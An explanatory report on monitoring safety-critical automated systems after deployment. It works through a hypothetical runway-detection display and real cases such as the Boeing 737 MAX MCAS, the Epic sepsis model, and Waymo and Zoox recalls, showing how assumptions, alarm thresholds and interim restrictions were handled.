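Engineers first check the data, because a counting error can cause an alarm. If one airport reports visibility in miles and the software reads the figure as kilometres, a visibility of 5 miles counts as haze although it is just outside the range. Engineers can quickly cross-check the data against image contrast and the flight log. They need a deadline, say three days, after which they treat the alarm as real, because otherwise an inconvenient alarm could stay under investigation for months.

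Next, they judge the immediate risk. When the developers set the limit for A1, they made the cautious assumption that crews catch only 90 of 100 wrong positions in haze. At 24 percent haze, this gives about 4.9 undetected errors per 100,000 approaches, so the system no longer meets its safety objective, which allows 2. However, the expected number of undetected errors in another month like December is 0.08, which is too low to justify grounding aircraft.

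The airline therefore tells crews to switch the display off when visibility is below 8 kilometres. This cuts the rate to less than 0.1 per 100,000. Crews lose guidance on about 400 approaches a month, but they can fly these without it. The restriction relies on a new assumption, that crews judge visibility correctly and remember the rule, so analysts should check the recordings for approaches flown in haze with the display on.

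The order of these steps can change. If the camera alarm goes off for one aircraft, the airline should switch off that display before anyone checks the data, because a day without it matters little. But where people depend on a system, withdrawing it can do harm. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a review of AI in hospitals, recommends responses to declining performance that range from recalibration to withdrawal, depending on the risk.

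Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has responded to a failure by first restricting when its cars can drive. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on. Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars were allowed to operate the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the American road-safety regulator. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

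A restriction also needs a condition for ending it. In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways six times. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it could identify and address the root causes. It began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving from 25 June. The second condition was stricter and interrupted freeway service for more than a month, but the first restriction had ended before Waymo understood the whole problem.

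To find the cause of the haze alarm, the hypothetical developer's engineers count hazy approaches at each airport. If most come from the three new cities, the haze will return every winter, but if they are spread over the old routes, the month may have been unusual. A data analyst could misread either pattern without help from someone who knows the timetable. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI*, which covers medical AI, similarly recommends that people from several disciplines interpret such signals together and that organisations record how they responded.

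Suppose the new routes are the cause, and the engineers now expect 12 percent haze over a full year. They put this value into the safety assessment in place of 5 percent and compare their options.

| Response (invented) | Undetected errors per 100,000 approaches at 12 percent haze |
|---|---|
| Change only the number in A1 | 2.5 |
| Keep the display off in haze | 0.1 |
| Install a new model that makes half as many errors in haze | 1.3 |
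| Show that crews catch 99 of 100 errors in haze | 0.3 |

The developers can't simply rewrite A1 as "at most 12 percent", because the result would exceed the objective of 2. They can revise it if they also improve the model or find better evidence about crews. Gathering evidence wouldn't change the aircraft, but it may be the cheapest option because it needs simulator sessions instead of a new model. If the sessions show that crews do catch only 90 of 100, the restriction has to stay until a better model is ready.

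### The Part 21 process as a model

Aviation already has a procedure that leads from a report to a compulsory correction. Under Part 21, the European rules for aircraft design, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The company that holds the design approval collects and analyses reports of failures, malfunctions and defects.
2. If it identifies a possible unsafe condition, it reports this to EASA within 72 hours.
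3. It investigates the cause and tells EASA what it has found and what it proposes to do.
4. EASA decides whether an unsafe condition exists and is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft.
5. If so, the company proposes corrective action or inspections for EASA's approval.
6. EASA issues an airworthiness directive, which names the unsafe condition, the affected aircraft, the required action and the deadline.
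7. The company supplies instructions, and operators must carry out the action.

The runway developer should copy two features of this process. An authority outside the company makes the decision, and the deadline depends on the risk, from days for a dangerous defect to possibly months for a mild one. A directive can also require an interim measure, such as an inspection or an operating limit, while the company works on a permanent fix.

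The process starts from signs of danger, so the haze alarm might never trigger it. The developer could avoid this by agreeing with EASA beforehand that certain results, such as haze above A1's limit of 9.5 percent over a year, count as a possible unsafe condition.

### Corrections that break other assumptions

Suppose the developers retrain the network with more hazy images. Errors in haze fall from 20 to 10 per 10,000 approaches, but errors in clear air rise from 1 to 3. If 12 percent of approaches are in haze, the expected number of wrong positions rises from 6.6 to 7.7 a year. But undetected errors fall from 2.5 to 1.5 per 100,000 approaches, because crews catch a larger share of errors in clear air than in haze. So whether the new model is an improvement depends on A3, the assumption about who catches errors.

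However, A3 may no longer hold after retraining. Crews learned to notice the old model's errors, perhaps because they made the runway outline jump. If the new model's errors are steady and plausible, crews may miss more of them. The new errors may also cluster at a different airport, which would affect A4. The detector that switches the display off outside the ODD may use values from inside the network, in which case its settings would no longer fit the new model and A6 would be affected. A1 is the only assumption that retraining cannot affect, because it concerns the weather.

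After retraining, developers therefore have to recheck every listed assumption that depends on the model, including those unrelated to the alarm. They also need to know which version of the model each aircraft has. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft for medical devices, lists poor version control after a model changes among the risks manufacturers should manage.

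Raising the threshold is also a poor response to an alarm. The alarm is evidence that the metric has moved, but it gives no reason to think passengers can tolerate more errors. Suppose the count of wrong positions reaches A2's action threshold of 30, an investigation finds no single cause, and someone proposes raising the threshold to 40, which is the limit itself. A component whose true rate was at the limit would then raise no alarm in about 48 percent of years, compared with 4.3 percent under the old threshold.

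A higher threshold can still be right. New simulator results might show that crews catch more errors than the developers assumed, which would raise the limit, or analysts might find that they had counted harmless errors. A useful test is whether the argument would have been valid before the alarm, as both of these would. The developers should recalculate the threshold from the safety objective, have the same independent reviewers check it, and deal with the current alarm under the old value. Without these rules, a threshold can rise gradually. Five increases of 10 percent each would take it from 30 to 48, well past the limit.

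### The Boeing 737 MAX and the assumed pilot response

The safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX relied on an assumption much like A3, although the system involved did not use machine learning. That system, MCAS, automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing assumed that if MCAS did this by mistake, pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it.

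Boeing had documented the assumption. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the American accident investigator, lists four parts of it: pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with normal use of the controls, would not need exceptional skill or strength, would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and would follow memorised procedures. Boeing used these assumptions, which agreed with FAA guidance, for all its models. It classified the hazard as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", partly because of them.

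Boeing also tested the assumption in a simulator, but it moved the tail surface directly instead of simulating the sensor fault that could cause the movement. A real fault would also have set off a stall warning that shakes the control column and triggered alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The test pilots therefore responded to the tail movement without these distractions.

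On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with one angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the other. The plane's flight-control software, MCAS, pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after a similar fault, killing 157 people. The NTSB found that the two crews responded differently from each other and that neither responded as Boeing had assumed. The model, the Boeing 737 MAX, had been in airline service for about 17 months before the first crash.

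The FAA issued an emergency directive nine days after the Lion Air crash. It described the symptoms of the sensor fault and instructed pilots to turn off the electric trim, which moves the tail surface, and to leave it off. The directive still relied on pilots to recognise the right problem among several alerts, which was the assumption in doubt. The second crash came four months later. The Ethiopian crew apparently turned off the trim, but the aircraft remained badly out of balance, and flight data suggest that the trim was on again shortly before the crash.

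The NTSB made seven recommendations, including that manufacturers consider every alert a fault could cause when they assess pilots' responses. Regulators grounded the aircraft, and the American grounding lasted until November 2020. FAA (2022) lists MCAS's use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and the extent of its control over the tail among the design's safety issues. Boeing's redesign compares readings from both sensors and lets MCAS act only once per event, so safety depends less on how pilots respond.

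Before approval, the useful metric would have been the time pilots took to turn off the trim in a simulator with all the alerts active. In service, it would have been the number of flights on which MCAS activated by mistake, with a threshold of one. This is an inference, but the flight before the Lion Air crash supports it. The same aircraft had the same fault, and a different crew turned off the trim only after several automatic movements. They turned it back on, then off again for the rest of the flight, and landed safely. A monthly evaluation would have come too late, because someone had to analyse the recording before the next departure.

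### The Epic sepsis model at another hospital

Epic Systems, an American supplier of medical-record software, sold hospitals a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed it with data from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hospitals that bought it relied on the assumption that it would work about as well on their own patients.

Epic's documentation gave customers an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, although little about the model was public. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The assumption that these figures would hold at another hospital was mostly implicit.

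*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, it flagged 18 percent of stays but missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases, and only 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis. It caught 183 sepsis cases that doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics, or 7 percent of all sepsis cases.

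Epic objected that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital must do before using the model. If Epic was right, the product's safety also depended on the assumption that hospitals would do this tuning, and somebody should have been checking that they did.

A research project, rather than routine monitoring, revealed the failure, and its results were published about two and a half years after the start of the period it studied. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the hospital had already turned the model off in April 2020, when the pandemic changed the hospital's mix of patients and caused spurious alerts. In 2022, the health news outlet STAT reported in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* that Epic had changed the model's definition of sepsis and now recommended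 training it on each hospital's own data before use.

Judging by the study's numbers, the hospital could probably have found the gap within weeks by measuring the AUC on its own patients. It had about eight sepsis cases a day, so it would have seen 100 within two weeks. With that many cases, the sampling error of the AUC is about 0.03, and the measured AUC was 0.13 below the lowest figure in Epic's documentation. Staff would also have needed time to confirm the diagnoses, but far less than two years.

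### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. Waymo's cars did stop, and the safety argument depended on them staying stopped until the bus had finished its stop. The cars also had an older feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The two behaviours would conflict only if the software wrongly classified a waiting car as blocking the bus.

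A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software in some cars then classified the car as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The older feature had not changed. Waymo explains the conflict in its report but does not mention any earlier assumption that the feature would stay harmless after an update, so it is unclear whether anyone had written one down.

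| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo installs the release across most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known event, which Waymo says its field monitoring identified |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October | Waymo's engineers find the cause while analysing a rise in such events |
| 30 October | Waymo decides on an urgent software fix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix |
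| 10 December | Waymo files a recall for 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this behaviour. The fix took 56 days from the first known event, and the report's chronology lists no restriction before then. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school, so a restriction was possible. The response was slow compared with the same-day restriction after the 2026 flood.

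It is also uncertain how much credit Waymo's monitoring deserves. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the regulator's investigation. The event they described happened in Atlanta on 22 September, the same place and date as Waymo's first known event, so the two may be the same.

Incidents continued after the fix. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus, and its software prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus had active signals. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the worker answered "No" and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The error came from the remote worker, who was supposed to catch the software's mistakes. Talk1370 (2026) reports that the investigators later added another Austin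 incident, from 25 March.

In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether Waymo's fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), and NHTSA has reached no finding. The count does not by itself show that the fix failed, because the period after the fix was several times as long as the period before. A rate per encounter with a stopped school bus would show more. NHTSA had asked Waymo for the number of encounters in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), along with its safety metrics and its procedures for grounding the fleet.

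The best metric would probably have been the share of these school bus encounters in which the car moved before the stop arm retracted, calculated separately for each software version. Waymo might have been able to estimate this before the August release by running recorded encounters through the new software. If the car had never driven on in 3,000 of these simulations, the rule of three would have put the rate below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. If it had driven on even once, Waymo could have found the conflict before the release reached the road. Both suggestions are inferences, since Waymo has not published which tests it ran.

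### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker and wait for the answer before proceeding. The design therefore relied on workers answering promptly, however many cars sent requests at once.

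Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced these confirmations during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. The procedure was deliberate, but it is unclear whether anyone had recorded how many simultaneous requests it could handle. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of remote workers to cars, according to the county's transport agency (SFCTA, 2026).

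Waymo (2026) reported to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo adds that not all the stops involved dark signals. The transport agency refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently confusing stops with cars. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the driving software mostly worked.

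The transport agency reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars, and that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and that one wait lasted 53 minutes. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software.

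Waymo detected dark signals from noon, but requests did not far exceed their usual volume until about 5 pm. It suspended the service less than an hour later, at about 5:55 pm. That was quick compared with the other cases, but a queue can grow fast. Suppose 20 remote workers (an invented number) each answer a request in 30 seconds, so they handle 40 a minute. If 50 requests arrive each minute, 200 are waiting after 20 minutes, and the newest waits five minutes for an answer.

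Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. The alert is close to a metric that could have helped on the day, but a better one would probably have been the number of requests per available worker, with a threshold below full capacity. Waymo could also have calculated the risk months earlier by multiplying the requests per car in a small outage by the number of cars a large one would affect. The past outages were evidence only for outages and fleets of similar size.

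### Monitoring that worked before anyone was hurt

These cases involve failures that attracted investigators, researchers or reporters. When monitoring works, an engineer may correct a number and nobody outside the company hears about it, so published cases probably make monitoring look worse than it is. In medicine, *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* found only a few recent reports on monitoring in operation.

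The best public example of success comes from Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company. On 26 August 2025, one of its vehicles made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. TechCrunch's *Zoox issues software recall over lane crossings* reports that Zoox then searched its driving data for similar events near intersections and had found 62 by 5 December, with no collisions.

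Zoox released a software update on 7 November that addressed some of the events. According to its recall report to NHTSA (2025), the company kept monitoring the vehicles and looking for root causes, then developed a second update for the remaining events and installed it on 19 December. The recall covered 332 vehicles. Continued monitoring helped Zoox address what the first update had missed before anyone was hurt.

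The success is limited because the search began with a dangerous event rather than a threshold Zoox had set in advance, and the full correction took 115 days. There were 62 lane crossings in that time, so the absence of a collision was partly luck. Estimating how much luck was involved would require knowing how many intersections the vehicles passed through.
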